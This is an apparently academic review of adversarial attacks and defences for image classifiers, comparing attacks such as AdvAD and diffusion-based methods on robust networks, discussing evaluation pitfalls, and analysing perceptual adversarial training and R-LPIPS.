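The loss on an FGSM example is small if the loss is low throughout the norm ball, which is the goal of training. But it is also small if the loss surface bends so sharply near the photograph that the gradient there points towards a harmless change. Suppose the loss on a photograph is 0.1. Raising one pixel value by the full budget would increase the loss to 4.0, while lowering it by the same amount would increase the loss only to 0.2. If a small bend near the photograph tilts the gradient the wrong way, FGSM lowers the pixel value, so the model is trained on the loss of 0.2 and never on the loss of 4.0. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it has a good chance of getting past the bend.

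Researchers call this gradient masking, and Tramèr and colleagues found clear signs of it. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step changes was 0.13 on an ordinary Inception-v3 and 0.02 on Kurakin and colleagues' network. That network had larger gradients than the ordinary one, so its loss surface was not simply flat.

The adversarially trained Inception-v3 probably has misleading gradients, because a single-step attack fooled it more often when computed on a different model. With the full perturbation budget of 16/256, the white-box attack made it misclassify 26.6% of images, while the same attack computed on an ordinary Inception-v4 made it misclassify 36.3%. An attacker with access to the target model's gradients should do better than one without, and did on an ordinary Inception-v3 (69.6% against 43.8%).

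The same paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds examples computed on other, fixed networks. These examples don't depend on the gradients of the network being trained, so distorting its own loss surface no longer helps it in training. The method targets transfer attacks, and one of the resulting networks won the first round of a 2017 defence competition. It offers little protection against white-box attacks. Li and colleagues attacked an Inception-v3 that they credit to this paper, and PerC-AL fooled it on 99.9% of images and AdvAD on 98.9%. AdvAD changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, about half the limit that Kurakin and colleagues used in training.

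Papers on transfer attacks still often use these Inception networks as targets. The two robust networks that ASA fooled more than 95% of the time are among them, and the two in the NatADiff tests probably are too.

### Multi-step training, AutoAttack and RobustBench

A badly tuned attack can make any network look robust, so PGD-trained networks are hard to evaluate with a quick test. AutoAttack addresses this with a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, FAB, and Square Attack. An image counts toward the network's robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed when misleading gradients cause the other three to fail.

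RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with l_infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the benchmark, reports that in a large study AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications. The organisers also invite attacks adapted to a particular defence, which can change the ranking. One CIFAR-10 network would rank first with its 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an adapted attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, just behind a network with 73.71%.

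On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous l_infinity record for robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 percentage points. The previous record was about 59.6%, which puts the new one at about 71%. The network is a very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion images. It also beat the l_2 and l_1 records, by 14.2 and 12.9 points. Later networks may have done better.

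Even the best of these networks misclassifies more than a quarter of photographs at 4/255, counting those it gets wrong without any attack. The ranking also covers only certain norms. LPA, which is bounded by LPIPS distance instead, completely defeated l_infinity-trained networks in tests by Laidlaw and colleagues.

### AdvAD and three rivals on four robust networks

Li and colleagues used white-box access to four robust ImageNet networks to test AdvAD, its extreme version AdvAD-X, and three other attacks designed to be hard to see. The table gives their success rates in percent.

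| Victim | Training attack | PerC-AL | AdvDrop | SSAH | AdvAD | AdvAD-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Single-step | 99.9 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 98.9 | 57.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Multi-step | 46.1 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 45.2 |
| Swin-B | Multi-step | 8.2 | 31.2 | 16.8 | 60.2 | 18.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Multi-step | 7.0 | 37.3 | 47.4 | 62.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | | 40.3 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 75.3 | 34.2 |

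The ResNet-50 comes from Salman and colleagues' 2020 study of how well robust ImageNet networks adapt to other tasks. They produced networks with several training budgets, and Li and colleagues do not specify which one they attacked. The Swin-B (a transformer) and the ConvNeXt-B (a modern convolutional network) come from a 2023 robustness benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

PerC-AL's success depends heavily on the victim model. It has the highest success rate of the five attacks on the Inception-v3 and the lowest on the Swin-B and the ConvNeXt-B. Testing only on the Inception-v3 would have suggested that hiding large changes in colour defeats adversarial training almost completely.

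The averages in the last row are not very informative, because the Inception-v3 raises all of them. Without it, AdvAD's average falls from 75.3% to 67.4%, SSAH's from 60.0% to 49.6% and PerC-AL's from 40.3% to 20.4%. AdvAD still has the highest average, though SSAH beats it on the ResNet-50.

AdvAD's results on the two newest networks are impressive compared with its rivals' results, but I don't consider them evidence that it breaks robust networks better than ordinary attacks do.

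The table has no row for PGD, which searches the same 8/255 ball but does not have to keep its changes small within that ball. The 8/255 bound is twice the 4/255 at which RobustBench tests ImageNet networks, so AdvAD's perturbations may have been larger than those the Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B were trained on. Li and colleagues ran AdvAD with smaller budgets only on an ordinary ResNet-50, where it succeeded on 98.6% of images at 4/255 and 87.4% at 1/255.

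The table also doesn't show how large the changes were. AdvAD's very small average change was measured on an ordinary ResNet-50, and its changes are probably larger on robust networks, as its lower SSIM in the DASH tests suggests.

AdvAD-X has the lowest average success rate of the five attacks, even though Li and colleagues fed its floating-point images to the target models without rounding them. Changes too small for an image file to record evidently fool most ordinary networks but not most robust ones.

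Li and colleagues left unrestricted attacks out of this test, arguing that success rates are comparable only when the attacks change images by similar amounts. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the average l_2 distance was 30.5 for DiffAttack, 52.4 for ACA and 75.2 for Natural Color Fool. The exclusion was sensible, but it means the table doesn't show how those attacks would do with white-box access to a PGD-trained network. The remaining attacks were not closely matched either. PerC-AL's largest change to a pixel value averaged about 33/255 on the same network, compared with less than 3/255 for AdvAD.

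The same paper also reports results for three purification methods, which clean the image before an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it. Of the five attacks, AdvDrop had the highest average success rate, at 39.1%, followed by AdvAD at 37.4%, and AdvAD-X had the lowest, at 17.1%. Against denoised smoothing, all five attacks had success rates between 27.6% and 30.1%. AdvAD-X reached 27.6% while making almost no change to the image, so most of these successes are probably mistakes that the classifier makes on purified images even without an attack.

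### Diffusion attacks on four Inception networks

Yuhang Chen and colleagues tested their query attack, latent ZOsignSGD, and several transfer attacks on four adversarially trained networks. Judging by their names, one appears to be the network of Kurakin and colleagues, and the other three appear to come from ensemble adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Each transfer result is an average over nine surrogate models.

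| Attack | Inception-v3, single-step | Inception-v3, ensemble 3 | Inception-v3, ensemble 4 | Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 90.3 | 83.2 |
| DiffAttack | 42.6 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| ACA | 35.4 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 |
| APA-GC | 14.9 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 19.6 | 16.5 |
| Query attack, 60 per step | 15.9 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 21.3 | 15.5 |
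| Query attack, 120 per step | 10.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

The query attack was the strongest on every network when it used 120 queries per step, or at most 720 per image. With half as many queries, it left average accuracy only one point lower than APA-GC did, and APA-GC was stronger on two of the four networks. Adding the diffusion model's guidance towards the most likely wrong class cut average accuracy further, to 5.5%, but raised FID from 59.2 to 67.8.

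Adversarial training did little to protect against these attacks. An ordinary Inception-v3 was 34.5% accurate under DiffAttack, 32.8% under ACA, 12.4% under APA-GC and 5.3% under the larger query attack. The three adversarially trained versions of that network were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate under DiffAttack. Under the other attacks, they were at most 5 points more accurate, and in one case slightly less accurate.

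This is good evidence that single-step and ensemble training do not protect against redrawn photographs. Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble training to resist pixel changes of a limited size, so the result is not very surprising, and we can infer little from it about PGD-trained networks. The query attack would also get past gradient masking, since it never uses the victim's gradients.

### How images that were already wrong inflate success

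If a network misclassifies a share e of unaltered images, and an attack fools it on a share S of the rest, the share of wrong answers after the attack is

S_all = e + (1 − e) · S

provided that the images it already got wrong stay wrong. An attack that does nothing at all therefore scores e. With e at 20%, an attack that fools the network on 10% of the remaining images scores 28%, while one that fools it on 90% scores 92%. The weak attack gains 18 points and the strong one only 2.

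Li and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They computed the attacks on the underlying network alone, then applied 100 rounds of smoothing. Their table includes a row for unaltered images, so readers can calculate S.

| Noise level | Wrong without attack (%) | Wrong under AdvAD (%) | S for AdvAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
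| 0.25 | 17.3 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.50 | 30.3 | 36.8 | 9.3 |
| 1.00 | 46.8 | 50.4 | 6.8 |

At the highest noise level, for example, S is (50.4 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8), or 6.8%. AdvAD causes fewer new errors as the noise increases, but its published success rate nearly doubles, which makes it look more effective against heavier smoothing. Most of the errors counted in the published rate are caused by the noise itself.

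The success rates in the table of robust networks probably also include photographs that the networks misclassify without any attack. Li and colleagues write that a modified PGD "fails to attack all the models", yet it still scored between 2.5% and 7.1% on ordinary networks, which looks like their normal error rate. Such photographs may therefore account for most of PerC-AL's 8.2% on the Swin-B and 7.0% on the ConvNeXt-B.

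Counting only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack can also change how the networks compare. After DiffAttack, Inception-v3 (ensemble 4) misclassified 59.1% of all images and Inception-ResNet-v2 misclassified 48.8%, a gap of 10.3 points. With the correction, the rates are 48.0% and 43.3%, so more than half of the gap comes from the networks' different accuracy on unaltered photographs.

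Both ways of counting errors are valid. Robust accuracy reflects every error, whatever its cause, which is what matters to someone who depends on a classifier. To measure the errors an attack adds, a researcher has to exclude images the classifier got wrong before they were altered. If a paper reports accuracy on unaltered images, readers can calculate both measures.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

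The results for the query attack and AdvAD are hard to compare directly, because the two studies had little in common beyond the type of test set, 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs. The query attack reduced accuracy to 9.6%, an error rate of 90.4%, while AdvAD's average success rate was 75.3%. But the query attack was tested only on Inception-family networks, and AdvAD succeeded 98.9% of the time on the one such network in its test.

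| | AdvAD's test | The diffusion attacks' test |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | One single-step network, three multi-step | Four single-step or ensemble networks |
| Attacker's access | Gradients of the victim | Gradients of surrogates, or up to 720 queries |
| Limit on pixel change | 8/255 for AdvAD | None |
| Figure reported | Success rate | Accuracy left |

Success rates are comparable only if the attacked network is the same, with the same weights, because "a PGD-trained ResNet-50" can refer to several networks trained with different perturbation budgets. A network on RobustBench is a good choice because readers can check its accuracy under AutoAttack. If a new test gives a very different AutoAttack accuracy at the same budget, as the DASH tests did, its setup differs from the one RobustBench used.

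The gap between white-box and transfer attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network showed that the attacker's access to the model matters about as much. A transfer attack that succeeds less often than a white-box attack may still be the better method for someone who can't inspect the target model. Comparing the two mostly measures how much access to the gradients helps.

Distortion is harder to equalise, because different attacks keep different measures small. The query attack's images had a typical pixel error of about 17 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, more than twice AdvAD's maximum. A better test than one number per attack would run each attack on the robust victim itself at several strengths and plot success against LPIPS and a pixel norm. People would then look at images from the points where the attacks succeed equally often.

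Computing time also varies widely. For attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50, all run on the same graphics card, Li and colleagues report 25 seconds for PGD, 2,201 for AdvAD, 34,954 for DiffAttack and 82,239 for ACA. In the time AdvAD takes, an attacker could run PGD 88 times from different random starting points and keep the best result for each image. Comparisons with query attacks also need a limit on queries, because halving the query attack's budget removed most of its lead over APA-GC.

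Comparing the success rates requires the same denominator for each and an ordinary attack as a control. Neither study ran PGD or AutoAttack on its robust networks, so a reader can't tell whether a perceptual or generative attack succeeded because of how it changes images or because the network was easy to fool.

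## Why less visible attacks can fail on robust models

Attacks that make very small changes tend to do badly on the better robust networks. AdvAD-X, for example, fooled them far less often than AdvAD, which makes larger changes. An attack can fail this way because it penalises visible change too heavily for the network, which the attacker can correct, or because no attack can fool the network with so small a change. These two causes are easy to separate in a linear classifier.

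### The smallest change that flips a label

Suppose a classifier gives the right label as long as its margin is positive. The margin on the original image is m, and a change d reduces it to

m − w·d

where w holds one weight for every pixel value. The label flips when w·d reaches m. Among all changes of a given l_2 length, the one that points in the same direction as w lowers the margin most, by ‖w‖·‖d‖. The smallest change that flips the label therefore has length

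m / ‖w‖

Near a given image, a neural network's margin behaves roughly like that of a linear classifier. Adversarial training pushes the network to keep its margin positive throughout the norm ball, and one way to do that is to reduce ‖w‖, which makes the response flatter. If ‖w‖ falls to a tenth of its value and m stays the same, the smallest successful change becomes ten times as long. A robust network may also be less confident, which lowers m and offsets part of this gain.

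Finding the closest misclassified image exactly is hard for a real network. As Yuhang Chen and colleagues explain, attacks therefore usually minimise a weighted sum of the distance and a classification loss. For the linear classifier, such an attack would

minimise (m − w·d) + c‖d‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = w/(2c), which lowers the margin by ‖w‖²/(2c). The attack reaches the boundary only if

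c ≤ ‖w‖² / (2m)

Cutting ‖w‖ tenfold cuts this limit a hundredfold. The gradient of the classification term becomes a tenth as large while the penalty stays the same, so the attack makes a change a tenth as long, and each unit of that change lowers the margin by a tenth as much. The table shows the effect for m = 1 and an attacker who chose c = 0.4 on the ordinary classifier.

| | Ordinary, ‖w‖ = 1 | Robust, ‖w‖ = 0.1 |
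|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that works | 1 | 10 |
| Largest c that works | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Length of the change at c = 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| Margin left at c = 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.9875 |

On the robust classifier, the attack barely changes the margin and stops without succeeding. Its images look more like the originals than before, so an average similarity score that includes failed attacks would make the attack seem stealthier.

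In some attacks, including C&W with its usual settings, the loss no longer rewards changing the image further once the classifier misclassifies it. For these attacks, max(0, m − w·d) replaces m − w·d in the formula. The limit on c stays the same, but a successful attack stops at the decision boundary instead of overshooting it.

### Penalty weight or minimum distortion?

If c is too high for the attack to work, an attacker can lower it until the attack succeeds. In the example, c = 0.005 produces a change of length 10, which reaches the robust classifier's boundary. No value of c makes a shorter change succeed. Searching over c therefore restores the success rate, but the altered images are less similar to the originals than they were in the attack on the ordinary classifier.

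Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness Beyond Perceptual Limits*, varied such a weight in an attack on a robust CIFAR-10 network. They ran PGD inside an l_infinity ball on

maximise L(θ, x′, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x′)

and published the network's predictions for five example images. The table counts how many of the five the network got wrong.

| Pixel bound | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
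|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 24/255 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32/255 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

At λ = 2, raising the bound from 16/255 to 24/255 made no difference, so the penalty probably stopped the attack. Five images are only an illustration, but they show how sharply success can depend on a setting that many papers keep the same for all victim models.

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured the minimum distortion more directly, by attacking 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each image, the researchers ran three steps of l_2 PGD and used binary search to find the smallest budget that changed the label. This attack has no similarity penalty, so a badly chosen penalty weight can't explain the results. Changing the label took an average l_2 change of 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It took 14.69 for a ResNet-50 trained to rely on the parts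 of an image that people use, although that network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

These numbers are better for comparing networks than as absolute distances. The search stopped at a budget of 10, so the reported distances must be on a different scale. Three steps of PGD may also miss smaller changes that would fool the network.

Some networks take larger changes to fool even without adversarial training. More accurate networks generally needed larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70), and the most accurate, a giant vision transformer, needed changes about as large as the adversarially trained networks did. An attack tuned on an old ResNet could therefore fail on a modern network that was not trained to resist attacks.

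### Why changes that fool robust models look like another class

Changes that fool robust models tend to have recognisable content, so people are less likely to overlook them than noise in foliage, which often goes unnoticed. This makes it harder to use a larger change without people noticing.

An attacker can adjust the pixels of a photograph to raise a network's score for another class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports that on an ordinary network this generally produces a grainy version of the original. Santurkar and colleagues had found that on an adversarially trained network the same procedure produces images that closely resemble the other class. Researchers say that such a network has perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that affect its scores most are also meaningful to people.

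Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, offer a simple model of how this could come about. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of examples.
- Each of many weak features has an average of only ηy, with random noise of standard deviation 1 on top.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on that average. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which is small next to the noise, the average has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. Training against such shifts leads to a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. To fool this classifier,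 an attacker has to overwrite the strong feature, which is the only one that reliably indicates the class.

The loss of accuracy is unavoidable in this model. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on unaltered examples is at most 19% accurate under the attack.

The argument partly applies to photographs, though their features don't divide so neatly into strong and weak. Adversarial training stops a network from responding to small pixel changes, which people also ignore. The features it still responds to are then more likely to be ones that people respond to, such as the shape of an ear.

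Kaur and colleagues also found aligned gradients under randomised smoothing, so they aren't specific to PGD training. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the converse by training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, which made the classifiers significantly more robust.

*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports perceptually aligned gradients in networks trained with a small perturbation budget, even though these networks are not very robust. An attacker who sees recognisable features appear in the image therefore can't conclude that the network is hard to fool.

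### When the person changes their mind too

If the change is large enough, a person may also see the other class. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues call the human judge the oracle. They call an image in a norm ball oracle-invariant if people give it the same label as the original, and oracle-sensitive if they give it a different one. The handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited into other digits are oracle-sensitive. If the network gives such an image the same new label that people do, the attack has not fooled it.

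On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues treat every change within 8/255 as oracle-invariant, meaning that it doesn't change the label a human would give. At 16/255, some images look partly modified while others look unchanged. At 32/255, many attacked images have a new human label, though they don't say how many. Because labelling such images is expensive, they use the network's own prediction for a strongly attacked image in place of a human label during training.

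The network used to compute a perturbation matters as much as the size of the bound. Large perturbations computed on an ordinary network don't change the human label, while those computed on a robust network tend to make the image resemble another class. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also produces images that keep their human label. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 kept 15.8% accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient attack, and 26.5% under Square Attack. Most of this gap probably exists because Square Attack searches less well, so it is a poor estimate of how many GAMA-PGD successes are false, meaning that the human label changed too. The gap was already about 10 points at 12/255, a bound within which Addepalli and colleagues consider changes imperceptible.

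The similarity score LPIPS is usually computed with an ordinary AlexNet. That version failed to distinguish changes that alter which object people see (oracle-sensitive) from changes that don't (oracle-invariant), while LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained network separated them well. Two attacks with the same published LPIPS could therefore differ in whether people still see the original object.

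The weight λ in the CIFAR-10 experiment can therefore help keep the attack from changing the class a human sees. At λ = 0, the changes were smooth and resembled other classes. At λ = 1, the images looked like their originals, and the attack still fooled the network on most of the five examples. Addepalli and colleagues recommend the smallest weight that preserves the human label for most images, since a higher weight only weakens the attack. Some of the successes lost by adding a moderate penalty were not real successes, because a human would also have assigned those images a new label.

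### Do the changes fall on the parts that people use?

Linsley and colleagues also tested the connection with human vision using data from ClickMe, an earlier project in which people marked the parts of photographs that matter for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. For each network, the researchers correlated maps of these parts with the smallest change that fooled it. A high correlation means that the attack altered the parts people had marked.

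The correlation was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79% accuracy on ImageNet, and −0.15 for the giant vision transformer, which has almost 90% accuracy. Fooling the transformer therefore takes large changes, but these mostly miss the features people use to recognize the object. This is a problem for any simple account of the trade-off, because a network can be hard to fool even if the attacker doesn't have to redraw the object.

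Fooling adversarially trained networks took large changes, which aligned moderately with the features that matter to humans. Feng, Linsley and colleagues likewise report in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later version of the study, that adversarial training increased both the size of the smallest successful change and its alignment with those features. Yet in the earlier version, attacks on adversarially trained networks still altered the background at least as much as the object. Only attacks on the networks trained on the ClickMe maps concentrated on, for example, a monkey's face and left the rest alone.

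This makes me doubt most small changes that fool robust ImageNet networks would also confuse a person. The ClickMe maps record where people look, not what they see there, so an attack can score well by adding meaningless noise to a face. There is stronger evidence that changes resemble another class when the budget is large, especially on CIFAR-10 thumbnails.

### Varying one setting of one attack

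Comparisons between attacks mix many differences at once. An experiment that changes a single setting shows more clearly what extra success costs.

*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion separately for each photograph, using a loss that is lower when the classifier gives a wrong label and the pixels change little. It then adds noise to the photograph's latent for t* steps and removes it, using the same loss to guide the denoising. A higher t* erases more of the original, so the attack can change the image more. Raising t* from 2 to 10 increased the success rate and lowered SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original.

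They also prove that, with high probability, the squared distance between the original latent and the finished one is at most

σ² · ( Cσ² + d_z + 2√(−d_z · log δ) − 2 log δ )

where σ is the noise scale at t*, d_z is the number of values in the latent, C limits the size of the predicted noise, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Doubling σ² at least doubles the bound. This permits a larger change at higher t* but doesn't force one, so the measured fall in SSIM is the better evidence.

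This experiment attacked an ordinary MobileNet-v2 using that model's gradients. Yuhao Xue and colleagues also tried TRAIL on three Inception networks with ensemble adversarial training and fooled them on 62% to 66% of images, but they didn't vary t* in those tests. The MobileNet-v2 experiment shows a trade-off in the attack but doesn't test whether robustness makes that trade-off steeper.

Yuhang Chen and colleagues included robust models when they varied how strongly they guided their attack towards the most likely wrong class. The robust models are the four Inception-type networks with single-step or ensemble training. The table shows results for their ZOsignSGD attack with at most 60 queries per update.

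| Guidance scale | Robust victims: accuracy (%) | Robust victims: FID | Ordinary victims: accuracy (%) | Ordinary victims: FID | Ordinary victims: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 59.2 | 21.3 | 59.4 | 0.108 |
| 1.5 | 11.1 | 63.1 | 14.6 | 62.8 | 0.133 |
| 2.5 | 9.0 | 67.9 | 11.7 | 67.5 | 0.164 |

Stronger guidance fooled both groups of networks more often but made the images less like ordinary photographs, as measured by FID. The gains also shrank as guidance increased. On the robust networks, the first increase lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and raised FID by 3.9, while the next lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and raised FID by 4.8. With 120 queries per update, increasing guidance from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points and again raised FID by 4.8.

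FID worsened by almost the same amount for ordinary and robust networks, 8.1 and 8.7 points over the whole range. This loss of quality comes from the diffusion model, which adds features of the wrong class whichever network is under attack. None of the four robust networks had multi-step training, so the table can't show what happens when the minimum distortion is much larger.

*DASH* comes closer to that test. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network from RobustBench, adding a second stage to DASH raised the attack's success rate on untreated images from 72.9% to 100%, while SSIM fell from 0.985 to 0.946 and LPIPS rose from 0.0027 to 0.0115.

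### Is the trade-off general?

For a fixed classifier and a fixed measure of distance, there has to be some trade-off between an attack's success rate and how similar its images are to the originals. If an attacker always found the closest misclassified image, a stricter limit on distance could lower the success rate but never raise it. Actual attacks don't always find the closest one, so a better search can improve both success and similarity.

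Yuhang Chen and colleagues found that doubling their attack's queries without guidance made it stronger against the four robust networks and left FID unchanged. Searching for a better prompt embedding instead cut accuracy from 15.5% to 10.4% and raised FID only from 59.2 to 59.7. Both changes use more queries, whereas stronger guidance reduces image quality. DASH's learned weights also gave both higher attack success and higher SSIM than untrained weights on every type of robust network tested.

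A search method can look better only because it changes the image more. Yuhang Chen and colleagues compared their method, which updates the latent throughout the denoising, with a version that spends all its queries on the starting latent. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with equal settings, updating throughout reduced accuracy to 21.8%, compared with 34.5% for the other version, but it also had the worse LPIPS (0.108 against 0.096). When they raised the other version's latent bound from 0.1 to 0.15, it reached 20.9% accuracy with an FID of 58.9, compared with 21.6% and 59.8 for updating throughout. The two methods trade similarity for success about equally well, and the advantage of updating throughout is that it ran 4.5 times faster.

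An attacker can also change the measure of distance. In the linear classifier, the smallest l_infinity change that flips the label is m divided by the sum of the absolute weights, instead of m/‖w‖. Applied to the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with typical margins, the two formulas give:

| Classifier | Smallest l_infinity change | Smallest l_2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 0.03 | 3 |
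| Strong feature alone | 1 | 1 |

Training against l_infinity changes makes l_infinity attacks 33 times harder but l_2 attacks easier. The same can happen with perceptual distances, because a network whose output barely changes under pixel noise may still respond strongly to a small warp or colour shift. This may be why Jordan and colleagues got a stronger attack, with images closer to the originals, by adding a small warp to noise.

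Attacks that go outside the norm bound a model was trained against can still be visible. Fazlija and colleagues showed 346 people images from three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks, including Natural Color Fool and the probabilistic attack. None of the six attacks produced images that passed as unmodified.

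## Defences against perceptual and generative attacks

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kinds of change used in training, so one defence is to train on more kinds. Another is to clean each image before the network classifies it.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the min-max objective of adversarial training but replaces the norm ball with the set of images within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. LPA's search for a good penalty weight is too slow to repeat throughout training, so PAT uses Fast-LPA, which skips this search and the final projection. Some of the resulting images fall outside the bound. This would make a test unreliable, but in training it only means that the network trains on some harder images than intended. With Fast-LPA, PAT takes only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial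 training.

The network that computes LPIPS can be a fixed AlexNet or the classifier itself. If it is the classifier, the distance changes during training. LPIPS works fairly well even with an untrained network, which limits the problems this causes.

The table gives the percentage of images that several ResNet-50s classified correctly. "All" is the percentage of images on which the network withstood every l_infinity, l_2, warping and recolouring attack. On ImageNet-100, "All" also includes an attack that alters the frequency values in a JPEG file. "Worst of four" training uses whichever of the four CIFAR-10 attacks gives the highest loss.

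| Data and training | Unaltered | l_infinity | Warping | Recolouring | All | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT (own network) | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT (AlexNet) | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
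| ImageNet-100, l_infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, l_2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT (own network) | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT (AlexNet) | 75.7 | 46.8 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

On ImageNet-100, perceptual adversarial training (PAT) was more than twice as accurate as the best norm-based training under all five attacks, without training on any of them. On CIFAR-10, it did at least as well as training on the worst of the four attacks, in a quarter of the time. It was also more accurate against warps than a network trained only on warps, which scored 53.9%.

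Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by comparing pixel distances with LPIPS distances. Warps, colour shifts and noise that people notice about equally often lie at very different pixel distances from the original, so a norm ball covering them all would be too large to train on. Their LPIPS distances are similar, so one moderate bound can cover most of them. The claim that the attacks were unseen also needs qualifying. PAT did not train on a warping attack, for example, but nearly every image that was vulnerable to warping was also vulnerable to LPA, so PAT had trained on a region that contains many warped images.

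How much clean accuracy PAT loses depends on the comparison. An ordinary network classified 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so PAT lost 12 or 23 points, against 8 for l_infinity training. On ImageNet-100, where the ordinary network scored 89.1%, PAT with AlexNet lost no more than l_2 training. PAT also gave up some protection against l_infinity noise, especially on CIFAR-10. Although PAT trains against perceptual attacks, LPA still fooled every PAT network on at least 90% of images.

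### R-LPIPS: a weak defence or a looser bound?

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, report a much sharper failure. Their hardened version of LPIPS keeps AlexNet's parameters but relearns the weights on its activations, using sets of images that people have compared. During training, PGD alters one of the images to make the metric's output differ from people's judgements.

They then ran both attacks from Laidlaw and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 PAT networks, replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS and keeping the cutoff at 0.5. The figures are again percentages of images classified correctly.

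| Network | Perceptual PGD, LPIPS | Perceptual PGD, R-LPIPS | LPA, LPIPS | LPA, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT (own network) | 13.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAT (AlexNet) | 26.6 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks easily break PAT. But a distance of 0.5 in R-LPIPS may not mean the same thing as 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' LPIPS, because only R-LPIPS multiplies the activations by learned weights.

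Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the R-LPIPS bound is much looser. The researchers searched for pixel changes of at most 0.05 (about 13/255) that would maximise the metric. LPIPS exceeded 0.5 for nearly every ImageNet-100 image, while R-LPIPS stayed far below 0.5 even when the search targeted R-LPIPS itself. An R-LPIPS bound of 0.5 therefore seems to admit almost any pixel change of up to 13/255, and probably larger ones. Laidlaw and colleagues found that people often notice l_infinity attacks even at 8/255.

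Some of the extra images may still be ones PAT should handle, because a hardened metric would also admit barely visible changes whose size LPIPS overstates. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the changes in their example pictures as invisible, but they ran no study with viewers. A fair test would lower the R-LPIPS cutoff until people noticed its attacks as often as the LPIPS ones, and then compare accuracy. Without that test, the results show that PAT's protection ends soon after its training bound, as it does for norm-based training, but not how much of the drop in accuracy comes from imperceptible changes.

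### Training on composed edits

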